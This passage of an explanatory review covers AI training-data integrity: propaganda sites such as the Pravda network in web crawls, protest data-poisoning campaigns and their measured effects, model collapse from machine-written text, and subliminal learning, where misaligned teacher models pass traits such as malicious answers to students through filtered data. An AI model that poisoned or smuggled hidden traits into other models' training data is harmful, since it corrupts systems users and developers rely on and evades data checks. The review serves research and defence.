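Citations are also weak evidence about training. A model that learned a false claim from its training data could repeat it without citing anything. Gemini gave 14 of the 21 answers that supported false claims, but almost all the citations of Pravda sites came from Copilot. The experiment doesn't show whether Gemini learned those claims in training, found them on other websites or agreed with the questions.

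*Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), from the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), looks for the Pravda network in Common Crawl, a web archive used as a source of AI training data. The archive held 37 articles from the English-language Pravda site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. The site makes copying easy by publishing a sitemap, a list of its pages that crawlers can follow. Not all archived pages become training data, however. If these pages passed FineWeb's filters at the 8.7% rate measured for general web pages, about 3,500 would remain.

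DFRLab then tested whether a model had learned propaganda from other sources. It gave Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large open model not trained as an assistant, the opening sentence of an article about Ukrainian laboratories from the Russian state outlet RT. The model reproduced the rest almost word for word. Common Crawl had archived the article at least 17 times in 2023. This is strong evidence that the model's training data contained the article or copies of it, but it doesn't show that the model treated the claims as true or would repeat them when asked an ordinary question.

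The same test found no sign of articles from Reliable Russian News, another propaganda site, although Common Crawl had stored nearly 10,000 of its pages. Meta, which made the model, may have filtered them out, or the model may have trained on them without memorising them. A Chinese operation called Glassbridge failed because its articles appeared only after a browser ran a script, so Common Crawl stored empty pages.

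DFRLab couldn't test the main Pravda articles in this way because Llama's training data ended in December 2023, before most of them existed. It still predicts that they will "almost certainly" skew future models, citing the 250-document result of Souly and colleagues. However, that study made models output gibberish, not propaganda. The prediction is more plausible for subjects or languages with little other text. Testing it would require a large open model with more recent training data.

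### Could a campaign make a model worse in general?

Poison Fountain's organisers want to damage AI models as a whole, which requires much more poison than changing a few answers. Halder and colleagues, in work published in September 2026, measured how much damage different amounts of poison do to general language ability. They compared each poisoned model's perplexity on clean text with that of a matching unpoisoned model, and fitted the relative increase with

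Δ(ε) = P_poisoned / P_clean − 1 ≈ C · ε^a,

where ε is the poison rate measured in tokens. C sets the overall size of the damage, and a determines how quickly it falls as the poison rate falls.

Their theory for smooth losses predicts a = 2, because at the best clean solution the loss has no slope, and a small shift δ in the parameters raises it only through curvature:

increase in loss ≈ ½ δᵀ G δ,

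where G is the curvature of the loss on clean test text. Since δ is proportional to ε, the increase is proportional to ε². For small increases, perplexity rises in the same proportion.

The researchers tested this by training five models, with 135 million to 1.3 billion parameters, on web text mixed with artificial conversations in which a trigger was followed by random characters or a passage in French. No single pair of values for C and a fitted all the runs. Both values drifted during training, and at comparable stages both were higher in larger models. A higher C increases the damage at every poison rate, but a higher a makes the damage fall faster as poison becomes rarer, so these trends don't necessarily mean that larger models are more vulnerable.

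Their explanation for exponents that are not whole numbers is that training stops before a model reaches the best solution. Learning is very slow in directions where the loss hardly curves, so some of the clean data's lessons remain unlearned. Suppose that after training time T this unlearned part has shrunk in proportion to T^(−β), while the poison's influence has grown in proportion to T^γ. Leaving out constants, the damage then has two competing parts:

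ε · T^(γ−β) and ε² · T^(2γ).

They are equal when T = ε^(−1/(β+γ)). Substituting that time into either part gives

Δ ∝ ε^(2β/(β+γ)),

so a = 2β/(β+γ), which is less than 2. Halder and colleagues measured the curvature of one small model and estimated that the exponent describing its many nearly flat directions, α, was about 0.33. Under their simplest assumptions a = 2 − 2/(2 + α), which comes to about 1.14. This value follows from the theory and is not a fit to the poisoned runs. The theory also assumes that the real training time was close to the balancing point, which the researchers have not established.

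To see how much the exponent matters, suppose, for illustration, that poisoning 1% of the tokens raised perplexity by 5%, such as from 20 to 21.

| Poison rate | Rise in perplexity if a = 2 | Rise in perplexity if a = 1.14 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.05% | 0.36% |
| 0.01% | 0.0005% | 0.026% |

The lower exponent makes rare poison far more harmful than smooth theory predicts, but the damage is still tiny at these rates. Even these rates are hard to reach. In a training set of 11 trillion tokens, 0.1% is 11 billion tokens. If each of the 40,000 archived Pravda articles were 1,000 tokens long and passed every filter, together they would make up about 0.0004% of the set.

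The present campaigns are unlikely to noticeably degrade a large model's general language ability. At four bytes per token, one terabyte of poisoned text a day comes to 250 billion tokens, or more than 2% of that training set every day, but a server can generate text much faster than crawlers will collect it. Common Crawl stored only a few hundred documents in six months from three sites that serve deliberately bad text.

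Public campaigns could do more damage to a particular skill. Faulty code competes mainly with other code, which is only part of the training data, and a model could become worse at programming while its average perplexity on web text might hardly change. Halder and colleagues didn't test this kind of poison. Their analysis also suggests that the power law may change at very low poison rates, so extending it to a small campaign could be wrong.

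### The ethical dispute

People who poison training data often present it as self-defence against AI companies that copied their pictures and writing without permission, sometimes ignoring instructions not to. They argue that suing is slow and expensive, that artists are free to change their own pictures, and that developers who want clean data can ask and pay for it. Shan and colleagues proposed Nightshade as a last defence against crawlers that ignore instructions not to copy. Poison Fountain's supporters also argue that regulation has come too late because the technology is already available worldwide.

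But poisoning may harm people who had no part in the copying. A programmer could accept faulty code from an assistant, and that code could fail in software someone else uses. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* warns of such collateral damage. The large companies that the protesters most want to reach also have the most money for filtering. DFRLab expects the most exposed to be smaller developers and makers of open models, who rely more on public crawls and usually check them less thoroughly.

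False news meant for crawlers can also mislead people. Reddit told AdNews that it had taken no action against r/poisonai because the posts were clearly satire. That defence is reasonable when readers recognise the joke, but it is weaker once other sites repeat the joke as news and a search tool presents it without its original context.

The case for poisoning is strongest when people alter their own work and crawlers can avoid the altered work by obeying robots.txt. It is much weaker when the aim is to make models unreliable for everyone, especially if the damage falls on users while the companies filter out most of the poison. Robbie Ford, a media researcher at Monash University, told AdNews that these groups' methods resemble those brands use to get favourable mentions from chatbots. The Pravda network also uses similar methods, so anyone who defends poisoning as a protest needs to justify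 the choice of target and the harm to likely victims, as well as the right to publish misleading text.

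## What happens when models are trained on earlier models' output

Most people who publish machine-written text, such as product descriptions and blog posts, are not trying to change an AI model. Crawlers collect this text along with everything else, and later models train on it. This can lead to model collapse, a loss of variety and accuracy that builds up from one model to the next. The risk depends on how much machine-written text developers use and how much human text they train on with it.

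### How much of the web is machine-written

In the newest measurement, *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) sampled 5.1 million pages from 71 Common Crawl snapshots and estimated that about 24% of pages in August 2026 contained text that a language model had written or edited. The share was close to zero before 2022, grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and grew by 8.1 points a year after that.

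The increase in machine-written text was uneven. Its share was 32.8% for pages entirely in English and 17.0% for pages with no English. It was 29.5% on .com sites but about 6% on .edu and .gov sites. Sites that few others link to, such as those of small businesses and local clubs, had a higher share (27.5%) than the most heavily linked sites (11.6%).

These figures depend on software that guesses from the style of a text whether a model wrote it, and the software makes two kinds of mistake. It misses some machine-written pages and wrongly flags some human ones. If it catches a share s of machine-written pages and wrongly flags a share f of human pages, then

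true share = (flagged share − f) / (s − f).

The main detector in the study flagged about 72% of machine-written English text in one test. It also flagged 4.5% of English pages from before 2022, when almost no web text came from language models. With those error rates, if the detector flagged 25% of pages, about 30% would actually be machine-written. Visokay and colleagues used a more complex version of this correction, with separate error rates for different kinds of page.

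The correction is much less certain for other languages. The detector caught only 36% of machine-written text in a non-English test, so the correction counts each page it caught as almost three. That test used models from around 2023 and left out French, Spanish and Japanese, among other languages. On pages that mixed English with another language, the detector flagged 28.5% even before 2022. Visokay and colleagues ran a second detector on the pages containing English, but their analysis suggests that it did little better than guessing on real web pages, so the 24% figure depends almost entirely on one detector.

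In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) at the Pew Research Center reported a much lower figure, finding signs of AI authorship on 10% of English pages in July 2026. They used the same archive and detector as Visokay and colleagues, but set the detector to flag fewer pages and did not correct for the machine-written pages it missed. At their setting, it wrongly flagged about 1% of old pages. Missed pages alone could explain the gap between 10% and 32.8% only if the detector missed more than 70% of machine-written text. Part of the gap may come from short pages, because Visokay and colleagues excluded pages with less than 500 characters of main text.

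The two studies agree better with other work on recent pages. Pew Research Center found signs of AI authorship on 35% of pages dated after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. It cautions in its methodology that only 10–15% of pages carry a date, and that these are not a random selection. Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, sampled newly archived English websites and also found a share of about 35% by mid-2025.

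Dolezal and colleagues found that machine-written pages were more alike in meaning than human-written ones. The average similarity between two pages, on a scale where 1 means identical, was 0.070 for machine-written pages and 0.053 for the rest. They found no significant sign that the spread of machine-written text had made the web less accurate or more uniform in style.

All these studies count a person's essay as machine-written if a model edited it heavily enough. They also describe web pages before developers filter them, which could raise or lower the share of machine-written text in a training set.

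### Training on a model's own text

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024), published in *Nature*, was the first well-known demonstration of collapse in language models. The researchers fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on Wikipedia articles, which lowered its perplexity on similar articles from 115 to 34. They then split the training text into blocks of 64 tokens, had the model write the next 64 tokens after each block, and trained the next model on the results. They repeated this for several generations, keeping the amount of training text constant.

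When later generations trained on none of the original articles, their perplexity worsened by 20 to 28 points. They still did far better than the model before any fine-tuning, so they had kept part of what the first generation had learned. In a second version, each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original articles, and performance fell only slightly. That version also trained for twice as many passes through the data, so the original articles may not fully explain the smaller drop.

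More and more of the text consisted of passages to which the first model would have assigned a high probability. Later generations also produced some passages that the first model would almost never have produced. Given a prompt about medieval church towers, the first model continued with a muddled account of church architecture. The next model mentioned a St. Peter's Basilica in Buenos Aires, and by the fifth generation the continuation was about something translated into more than 100 languages.

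Shumailov and colleagues trace such damage to three sources of error. The main one is statistical. Each generation sees a limited sample of the previous model's output, and whatever the sample leaves out is lost. The second arises when a model cannot represent the data correctly, as when someone fits a single bell curve to data with two peaks. The third comes from the training procedure, which may fail to find the best model even with unlimited data. Each generation adds its own errors to the ones it inherits.

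Collapse probably looked faster in this experiment than it would have with random sampling. The models wrote each continuation using beam search, which looks for a highly probable text instead of drawing words at random. This removes unusual wording before the next generation trains. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) lists such settings among the factors that speed up collapse. The model was also tiny by present standards, and the researchers only fine-tuned it because repeating the pretraining for every generation would have cost too much.

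### The calculation for a bell curve

The statistical error is easiest to follow in a model with only two parameters, a mean and a variance (the average squared distance from the mean). Suppose the real data follow a bell curve, or Gaussian distribution, with variance σ². The first model is a bell curve fitted to n real samples. Each later model is a bell curve fitted only to n samples from the model before it.

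The usual way to fit the curve is maximum likelihood, which chooses the parameters that make the samples most probable. Its estimate of the variance is the average squared distance of the samples from their own mean. That estimate is slightly too small on average, because the mean of the samples lies closer to them than the true mean does. The average squared distance from the true mean is σ². The sample mean misses the true mean by an average squared distance of σ²/n, and the expected estimate is smaller by exactly that amount:

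expected estimate = σ² − σ²/n = (1 − 1/n) σ².

Every round multiplies the expected variance by the same factor. With 100 samples per round, the expected variance after 100 rounds is

0.99^100 ≈ 0.37,

or 37% of the true value. In a typical run the loss is worse, because a few runs that keep a large variance pull the average up. The median run keeps only about 13%.

Dividing by n − 1 instead of n removes the bias in each variance estimate, but it doesn't prevent collapse. Shumailov and colleagues proved that the variance still shrinks to zero in the long run, with probability 1, while the fitted curve drifts further from the real data. The expected variance stays at 100% of the original only because a shrinking number of runs with very large variances offset the decline in the others. After 100 rounds of 100 samples, the median variance would be about 36% of the original.

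This shrinkage is slow when samples are plentiful. Under maximum likelihood, the expected variance halves in about 69 rounds with 100 samples per round, but takes about 690,000 rounds with a million. Shi, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at Model Collapse*, therefore consider the loss of variance too slow to matter much in practice. They found faster damage in diffusion models, image generators that turn random noise into a picture step by step. They trained one on 32,768 small photographs, then trained each new model on the previous model's pictures. The early models produced new images, but within several rounds the models could only copy their training pictures. The pictures had gathered into tight clusters of near-duplicates, which are easy to memorise, though their overall spread had changed little.

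### Why rare cases vanish first

If something makes up a share q of a model's output, the chance that it is completely absent from M samples is

(1 − q)^M.

A sample of 1,000 outputs from a model is almost certain to include something that makes up 1% of its output, since the chance of missing it is about 0.004%. For something that makes up 0.1%, the chance of missing it is 37%. If the next model only reproduces the frequencies in its training sample, it gives the missing case a probability of zero, and no later model can recover it.

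Even when a rare case survives, its frequency becomes unreliable. A case expected 10 times in a sample may easily appear 7 or 13 times, and the next model learns that accidental frequency instead of the true one. The count of a case expected 500 times rarely strays by more than a few per cent in one round. Eventually the random changes eliminate all but one outcome. Shumailov and colleagues note that each outcome's chance of being the last one left equals its original share, so a case that began at 0.1% has one chance in a thousand.

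Language models can write sentences that aren't in their training data, so they may keep giving some probability to a case the data lacks. But they still need examples to learn an uncommon fact or word, and text that follows common patterns won't contain those examples.

### Keeping the old data

The bell curve collapses because every round discards all the earlier data. On the real web, old pages usually remain available when new ones appear. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, tested both discarding the earlier data and keeping it. They found that collapse no longer occurred when each model trained on the original real data together with all the synthetic data produced so far.

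The bell curve shows why this helps. Suppose that each round adds n samples from the latest model to everything collected before. By round t + 1, the new batch makes up only 1/(t + 1) of the pool, so it moves the fitted mean μ by only that fraction of its sampling error e:

μ_(t+1) = μ_t + e_t / (t + 1).

The average squared size of e is at most about σ²/n. The total variance of the fitted mean therefore stays below

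(σ²/n) × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …) ≈ 1.64 σ²/n,

however many rounds there are. If every round replaced the data, each sampling error would count in full and there would be no such limit.

Turgeman and Tirer (2026) proved in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* that the expected fitted variance in this process equals σ² minus the variance of the fitted mean. They also proved that, whatever the size of later batches, the expected variance never falls below (1 − 2/n) times the true value, where n is the number of real samples at the start. With 100 real samples, the expected variance stays at or above 98% of the true value, compared with 37% after 100 rounds of replacement.

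However, accumulation keeps the original sample's errors. A variance estimated from 100 real samples is typically off by about 14%, and adding synthetic data can't correct that because the synthetic data contain no new information about the real curve. Turgeman and Tirer also calculated that if training starts with 20 real samples and each round adds 10 synthetic ones, the mean squared error of the fitted mean rises by 74% and never comes down.

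### Does accumulation only delay the damage?

Critics of the optimistic view argue that keeping old data slows or limits the damage without preventing it. One reason is that real data make up a shrinking share of the pool. If every batch is the same size and all new data are synthetic, the original data make up 1% of the pool after 99 further batches. Training on the whole pool also becomes more expensive every round, so a developer with a fixed budget would have to train on a selection. In this example, about 99% of a random selection would be synthetic. Shi and colleagues tested fixed-size selections of this kind and report that their image models still moved from producing new pictures to copying old ones.

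Training on model output can also introduce errors other than random sampling error. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) examines screening, the step in which a statistician reduces a long list of variables to a short one before fitting a model. One of its datasets had 4,088 gene measurements for only 71 samples. When models supplied the labels for later rounds, screening dropped more and more of the genes it would have kept with real labels, so a model fitted afterwards couldn't use them. Accumulating data prevented this only if the relevant variables still ranked above the irrelevant ones under the combined labels; otherwise, more data only gave a more precise estimate of the wrong ranking.

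The dispute is partly about how researchers define collapse. Xie and Hu write that even a small proportion of synthetic data can induce collapse, which seems to contradict Gerstgrasser and colleagues. But some researchers use the word whenever synthetic data make a model worse than real data would have, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues mean an error that grows without limit. A model can collapse in the first sense but not the second, as in the bell-curve calculation, where the error rose by 74% and then stopped rising. A developer would still care about a permanent increase in error of that size.

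### How much fresh human data is enough

The web also keeps receiving new human writing, mixed with machine-written text that developers can't reliably separate from it. Turgeman and Tirer analysed this case for the bell curve. In round t, let r_t be the share of the new batch that is real, and let w_t be the new batch's share of the whole pool. Their product is the share of the pool that consists of fresh real data. The fitted curve converges to the true one exactly when these shares add up to infinity:

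Σ r_t · w_t = ∞.

With batches of equal size, w_t is roughly 1/t. If 10% of every batch is real, the sum is about 0.1 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …), which grows without limit, so the model eventually recovers the truth. The same holds for any fixed real share above zero, and even for one that falls towards zero as slowly as 1/ln t. If the real share falls like 1/√t, the sum is finite and some error remains forever.

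Turgeman and Tirer showed that when less than half of each batch is synthetic, the mean squared error of the fitted mean falls in proportion to 1/N, where N is the size of the pool. That is as fast as with purely real data, apart from a constant factor. When more than half is synthetic, the error falls only in proportion to N^(−2r), where r is the real share, so it can take a very long time to become small.

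| Synthetic share of each new batch | Growth in the pool needed to halve the error |
|---|---|
| 25% | 2 times |
| 75% | 4 times |
| 90% | 32 times |
| 99% | about 10^15 times |

Recognising the human samples helps greatly when most of the data are synthetic. Turgeman and Tirer calculated that, in a pool of a million samples of which 90–95% are synthetic, discarding every synthetic sample would increase the effective sample size about a thousandfold. When synthetic data are a minority, the benefit stays limited however large the pool becomes.

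They also trained a diffusion model repeatedly on photographs mixed with its own output. The pictures improved on the first model's whenever each round included new real photographs, but never without them. Adding more new photographs sped up the improvement. But when the synthetic share was high, improvement stopped after a while, which the bell-curve theory doesn't predict.

A likely reason is that an image model makes some error in every round even with plenty of data. *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (Khelifa, Turner and Venkataramanan, 2026) analysed diffusion models that train each round on fresh real data and the latest model's output. When the errors are small, an error made m rounds ago has a weight of about (1 − r)^(2m), where r is again the real share. An error from five rounds ago therefore has a weight of about 0.1% if half the data are fresh,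 and about 35% if 10% are fresh. Fresh data reduce the effect of old errors, but if every round adds new errors above some minimum size, the model never matches the real data exactly.

Dolezal and colleagues estimate that machine-written text made up about 35% of new English websites in mid-2025, which is below the 50% at which learning slows in the bell-curve model. The comparison is only suggestive, because the theory assumes that all synthetic data come unselected from the latest version of one model. Web text comes from many models, people have edited much of it, and it often contains facts that a person supplied in the prompt.

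### What the simple models leave out

People choose which outputs to publish, and this choice can matter far more than sampling error. If people in the bell-curve example kept only the outputs within one standard deviation of the mean (the most typical 68%), the variance would fall to 29% of its original value in a single round. That is a larger drop than the one expected after 100 rounds of 100 unselected samples. Zhang and Chen cite work by Qiao and colleagues showing that biased selection can speed up collapse.

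Selection can also preserve variety in the data. Shi and colleagues chose training pictures that were far from their nearest neighbours. Their models produced better and more varied pictures over successive rounds and were slower to start copying. Selecting for correctness can also add information that the model lacked. For example, a developer can have a model write thousands of programs, run them all, and train only on those that pass a test. The test results come from running the code, so they can correct the model's mistakes instead of repeating them.

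Developers now produce a lot of synthetic data on purpose, and experiments in which each model trains on everything its predecessor wrote are a poor guide to that practice. Dolezal and colleagues expect machine-written web pages to affect pretraining more than post-training, which relies mostly on newly generated data or on tasks that a program can score. But a test checks only what it was written to check. Generated programs could all pass and still be very alike, and a developer who measures only the pass rate would not notice.

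The bell curve also has a single variance, whereas a language model can lose variety in one subject and keep it in another. Languages and topics with little human text are the most at risk. Damage to them would barely change an average score. If a language made up 0.01% of the test text and the model's loss on it rose by half, the average loss would rise by only about 0.005%. The risk is also hardest to measure for these languages and topics. Visokay and colleagues had to use one error rate for all non-English text, and more than half of their non-English pages were in languages that none of their test sets covered.

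None of these studies found collapse in a deployed model. Turgeman and Tirer point out that generative models have continued to improve dramatically even though developers still train them on uncurated web data. Better training methods and more data could be hiding some damage. Nobody outside the companies that build these models can check, because that would require comparing a large model with an otherwise identical one trained only on human text.

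### Collapse needs no attacker

Xie and Hu distinguish collapse from data poisoning because no one intends collapse to happen. It only requires people to publish what a model wrote and a developer to train on it. Xie and Hu also distinguish collapse from a student model inheriting hidden traits from its teacher, which can happen in a single round of training and doesn't necessarily make the student worse.

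The errors behind model collapse can add up without anyone coordinating them, unlike scattered honest mistakes. If a rare word is missing from one model's output, the next model can't learn it from that output. Many people also use the same few models to write text they publish, so their text shares the same patterns. It pushes later models in the same direction, much as an attacker's contributions would, but without a target.

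Training only on text from before 2022 would avoid almost all machine-written text, but that older text contains no later events, discoveries or slang. Shumailov and colleagues expected data about real human interactions to become more valuable for this reason, but a developer first has to know which new text is human. Detectors help only partly. If 35% of a batch of English text were machine-written, filtering it with the detector that Visokay and colleagues used would leave a batch that was still about 14% machine-written, given the detector's measured error rates. Records of where data came from could identify human text without relying on its style.

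## How model-written data passes hidden traits to another model

Data written by one model can also carry hidden traits into another. This can happen in distillation, where a developer trains one model (the student) on the output of another (the teacher), usually to make a smaller, cheaper model that keeps much of the teacher's ability. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) showed in *Subliminal Learning* that traits can pass through data that have no visible connection with them. Developers often filter the teacher's output before training, but deleting every example of a bad habit may not keep the habit out of the student.

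### Owls in lists of numbers

In one experiment, researchers instructed one copy of a model from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family to love owls, then had it continue lists of numbers. They kept only the answers that were plain lists in a strict format, and fine-tuned a second copy of the model on those lists. The second copy had never received the instruction about owls, but it came to favour them too.

According to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), student models trained on lists of numbers from a teacher model named the teacher's favourite animal or tree more than 60% of the time. The figure was 12% for students trained on numbers from a teacher with no favourite, so fine-tuning on numbers can't by itself explain the difference. Computer code written by the teacher also passed on the preferences.

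Cloud and colleagues then used a misaligned teacher, one that tends to give harmful answers. They removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, but the student still became misaligned. In a more realistic version, the teacher wrote out its reasoning on maths problems, and the researchers kept only reasoning that reached the right answer and looked harmless. Students trained on this reasoning became misaligned, while students of aligned teachers did not.

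Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, trained two open models on numbers generated by a misaligned teacher model. Qwen2.5-7B then gave malicious answers 29.5% of the time, up from 0% before training. Llama-3.1-8B did so only 0.6% of the time.

Cloud and colleagues could not reliably find the traits in the data. They read many examples, asked language models to classify them, and put examples into a model's prompt to see whether it would pick up the trait.

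The transfer also mostly failed between different base models. Training on numbers from GPT-4.1 nano changed another copy of GPT-4.1 nano but not Qwen2.5. This suggests the numbers didn't contain an ordinary hint about owls, since an unrelated model should have been able to learn from that too. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did pass traits to each other, probably because OpenAI trained both from the same saved model. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, the version published in *Nature* in April 2026, therefore limits the effect to models with the same or "behaviourally matched" bases.

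### Why a copy moves towards its teacher

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps to explain this. In its simple form, teacher and student start from the same parameters θ₀, and the teacher has since moved by a small amount d. Let f(θ) be a model's outputs on some set of inputs, and let J be the Jacobian of f at θ₀, a table of how much each output changes when each parameter changes slightly. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about

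f(θ₀ + d) − f(θ₀) ≈ J d.

Suppose the student learns by reducing half the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's. At θ₀ the gradient of this loss is −J′J d, where J′ is the transpose of J. Training moves against the gradient, so one small step of size η changes the student's parameters by

Δθ = η J′J d.

The inner product of two movements is positive when they point in broadly the same direction. Here it is

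d′Δθ = η d′J′J d = η ‖J d‖².

A squared length can't be negative, so the step never moves the student backwards along the teacher's direction, whatever the inputs are. The inner product is zero only if the teacher's change didn't affect its outputs on those inputs.

For example, a model might have two parameters and one output, which rises by 1 for each unit of the first parameter and by 2 for each unit of the second. If the teacher has moved by d = (3, 0), its output has risen by 3. The student's step is then proportional to (3, 6), and the inner product with d is 9, the square of the rise in the teacher's output. The student has moved towards the teacher in the first parameter, but it has also moved in the second, which did not change in the teacher. Other inputs would produce other movements perpendicular to d, which can partly cancel, but the movement along d is never negative.

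The effect depends on the student and teacher sharing a starting point. If the student starts somewhere else, the gap between their outputs reflects every difference between the models, and closing that gap does not have to move the student along d. Cloud and colleagues confirmed the effect in a small image classifier. A student learned to recognise handwritten digits from its teacher's outputs without training on any pictures of digits or any of the outputs that stand for digits.

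The theorem covers only one small training step and doesn't guarantee that the student will acquire any particular behaviour. It also doesn't strictly apply to the owl experiment, because instructing the teacher to love owls doesn't change its parameters.

### What the student picks up

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) offers a likely explanation of how the trait passes from teacher to student. A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers added to a model's activations, its intermediate results, to push its behaviour in some direction. The researchers found that an instruction such as "You love cats" acts on the teacher much like a steering vector, and that the student learns a similar vector during fine-tuning. When they undid the student's change along that vector's direction, more than half of the trait disappeared.

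This helps to explain why some traits don't transfer. For four of 16 animals, including raccoons and frogs, the steering vector never made the original Qwen2.5-7B name the animal, and the students didn't learn to favour those animals either. Blank and colleagues suggest that a steering vector has some effects that fit its meaning and others that are accidents of one model's parameters. Filtering removes the effects that fit the meaning from the data but leaves the accidental ones, which a copy of the model can learn from.

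A test in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026) supports the idea that accidental connections matter. Hadley and Gultepe added random noise to a model's parameters and used the same noisy copy as teacher and student. The transfer became 1.9 times stronger in Gemma 2B and 1.3 times stronger in Llama 3.1 8B. The damage should have weakened the transfer if the signal consisted of meaningful associations. For example, a cat-loving model might write more nines because people say cats have nine lives.

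Each list contributes very little. Liu and colleagues scored each list by how much more probable it was when the model had the biased instruction than when it had neutral ones. At the start of training, this score barely predicted how training on a single list would move the student (correlations of 0.05 to 0.27). They then sorted the lists by score into ten groups and trained one student on each group. After 200 steps, the correlation between a group's average score and its student's movement towards the trait was 0.77 to 0.85. *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026) notes that demonstrations usually need tens of thousands of lists or other examples.

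### What replications confirm and limit

OpenAI has withdrawn fine-tuning for the models used in the original experiment, so nobody can now repeat it exactly. In *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) confirmed the effect in Qwen2.5-7B but found a weaker one in Gemma3-4B and almost none in Ministral-8B. The results in Qwen were uneven. Students of teachers that loved elephants, dogs or tigers named those animals less often than the controls did. Preferences for politicians transferred more strongly than preferences for animals. The control named Donald Trump in about 0.06% of its answers, compared with 78% for the student of a Trump-loving teacher. Chess moves also transmitted preferences, though less well than numbers did.

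A bigger dispute is whether transfer depends on the training method. Most experiments on open models use LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead of the original parameters. A setting called the rank determines the size of these matrices. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that transfer peaked at intermediate ranks and vanished when they trained all the parameters. But they used the same learning rate for every rank. When *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) tuned the rate separately for each rank, the peak disappeared, and the lowest ranks transferred the trait most strongly.

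*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) showed that training all the parameters can also pass on a trait, using Pythia-160M, a very small language model. Blank and colleagues had seen no such transfer in three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Calling the effect an artifact of LoRA is therefore too strong, but LoRA does seem to make it much easier to produce. OpenAI has not said how its fine-tuning service worked, so the original results don't show how much the effect depends on LoRA.

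Nief and colleagues also found that a student often showed the trait only when it was given the same instructions as in training, which limits the practical risk more than their other finding does. At one rank, a Qwen student of a wolf-loving teacher mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers under the usual instruction, but in only 12.9% when the researchers left the instruction blank. A tester who changes the instructions could therefore miss a trait that ordinary users would see.

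Tang and colleagues also found exceptions to the rule that teacher and student must share a base. They trained many pairs of small models and counted the students that favoured the target animal more than every control did. Among pairs with the same base, 97% of students did so, with a median gain of 35.3 percentage points. Among Pythia models that differed in both their starting parameters and the order of their training data, 19% did so, with a median gain of 0.8 points, though a few gained far more, up to 61.1 points. Transfer between different bases is possible but usually slight when the data are numbers. Preferences have passed between model families more successfully through ordinary prose.

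Part of the signal in these small models lay in how often each number appeared. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones drawn at the same frequencies, which destroyed any pattern in their order. In Pythia, 40–92% of the transfer survived, compared with only 5–36% in OLMo, another model family. Simple counts may not reveal the problem in every case, however. In the Qwen replication, a classifier trained to distinguish the lists of a teacher with a preference for pandas from ordinary lists did hardly better than guessing.

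### Finding and blocking hidden traits

Examining the trained student may reveal hidden traits better than examining its data. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) used numbers generated by a biased teacher to train student models that handle both text and images. An image generator drew a student's favourite animal more often when it used that student to process its prompts. The researchers also developed a method that identified the trait from the student's parameters for nearly every student, including those whose trait never appeared in the pictures.

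If a developer knows which trait to worry about, training can limit how much of it the student picks up. Liu and colleagues measured how far the student had moved towards the trait and penalised movement outside a narrow range. In Qwen2.5-7B, this cut malicious answers from 29.5% to 6.4% and answers favouring owls from 30.7% to 1.7%, close to the 1.1% before training. Accuracy on the number task hardly changed in Qwen but fell by about four points in most Llama runs.

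A method by Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, doesn't require knowing the trait. It adds a penalty for departing from the original model's predictions:

loss = ordinary loss + λ(t) · KL(original model ‖ student).

KL measures how much the two models' predictions differ. The weight λ(t) stays high for the first third of training, then falls steadily to zero. Across five open models trained on maths reasoning, ordinary fine-tuning raised the average probability of naming the teacher's animal by 3.3 points, and the penalty reduced that to 0.9. The models still improved by 22.2 points on the maths test, compared with 23.0 without the penalty. Some models did worse than these averages. Gemma still picked up 4.1 points of preference for the animal, down from 13.3, and Llama lost 7.3 points of its maths improvement. Rewording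 the prompts or freezing some of the model's layers worked less consistently.

Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*, try to discover an unknown trait as well as remove it. They have the suspect teacher write datasets for several different tasks and fine-tune the same base model on each. A trait should change every student by about the same amount, while useful skills should vary with the task. If Δ̄ is the average change in the parameters and S measures how the changes vary between tasks, the estimated direction of the trait is

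û ∝ S⁻¹ Δ̄.

In the simplest case, this divides the average change in each direction by its variance. For example, a trait with an average of 1 and a variance of 0.01 would score 100, while a skill with an average of 5 and a variance of 4 would score 1.25.

Removing this direction from a student eliminated its animal preference without harming its performance on the tasks Egan and colleagues measured. Amplifying it made the model mention the animal in answers to unrelated questions, which would let a developer identify the trait. But they tested only animal preferences in Qwen2.5-7B. Their method also returns a direction even when there is no trait, so a person still has to judge what it means. They have not tested traits that appear only under certain conditions, so the method could miss a backdoor.

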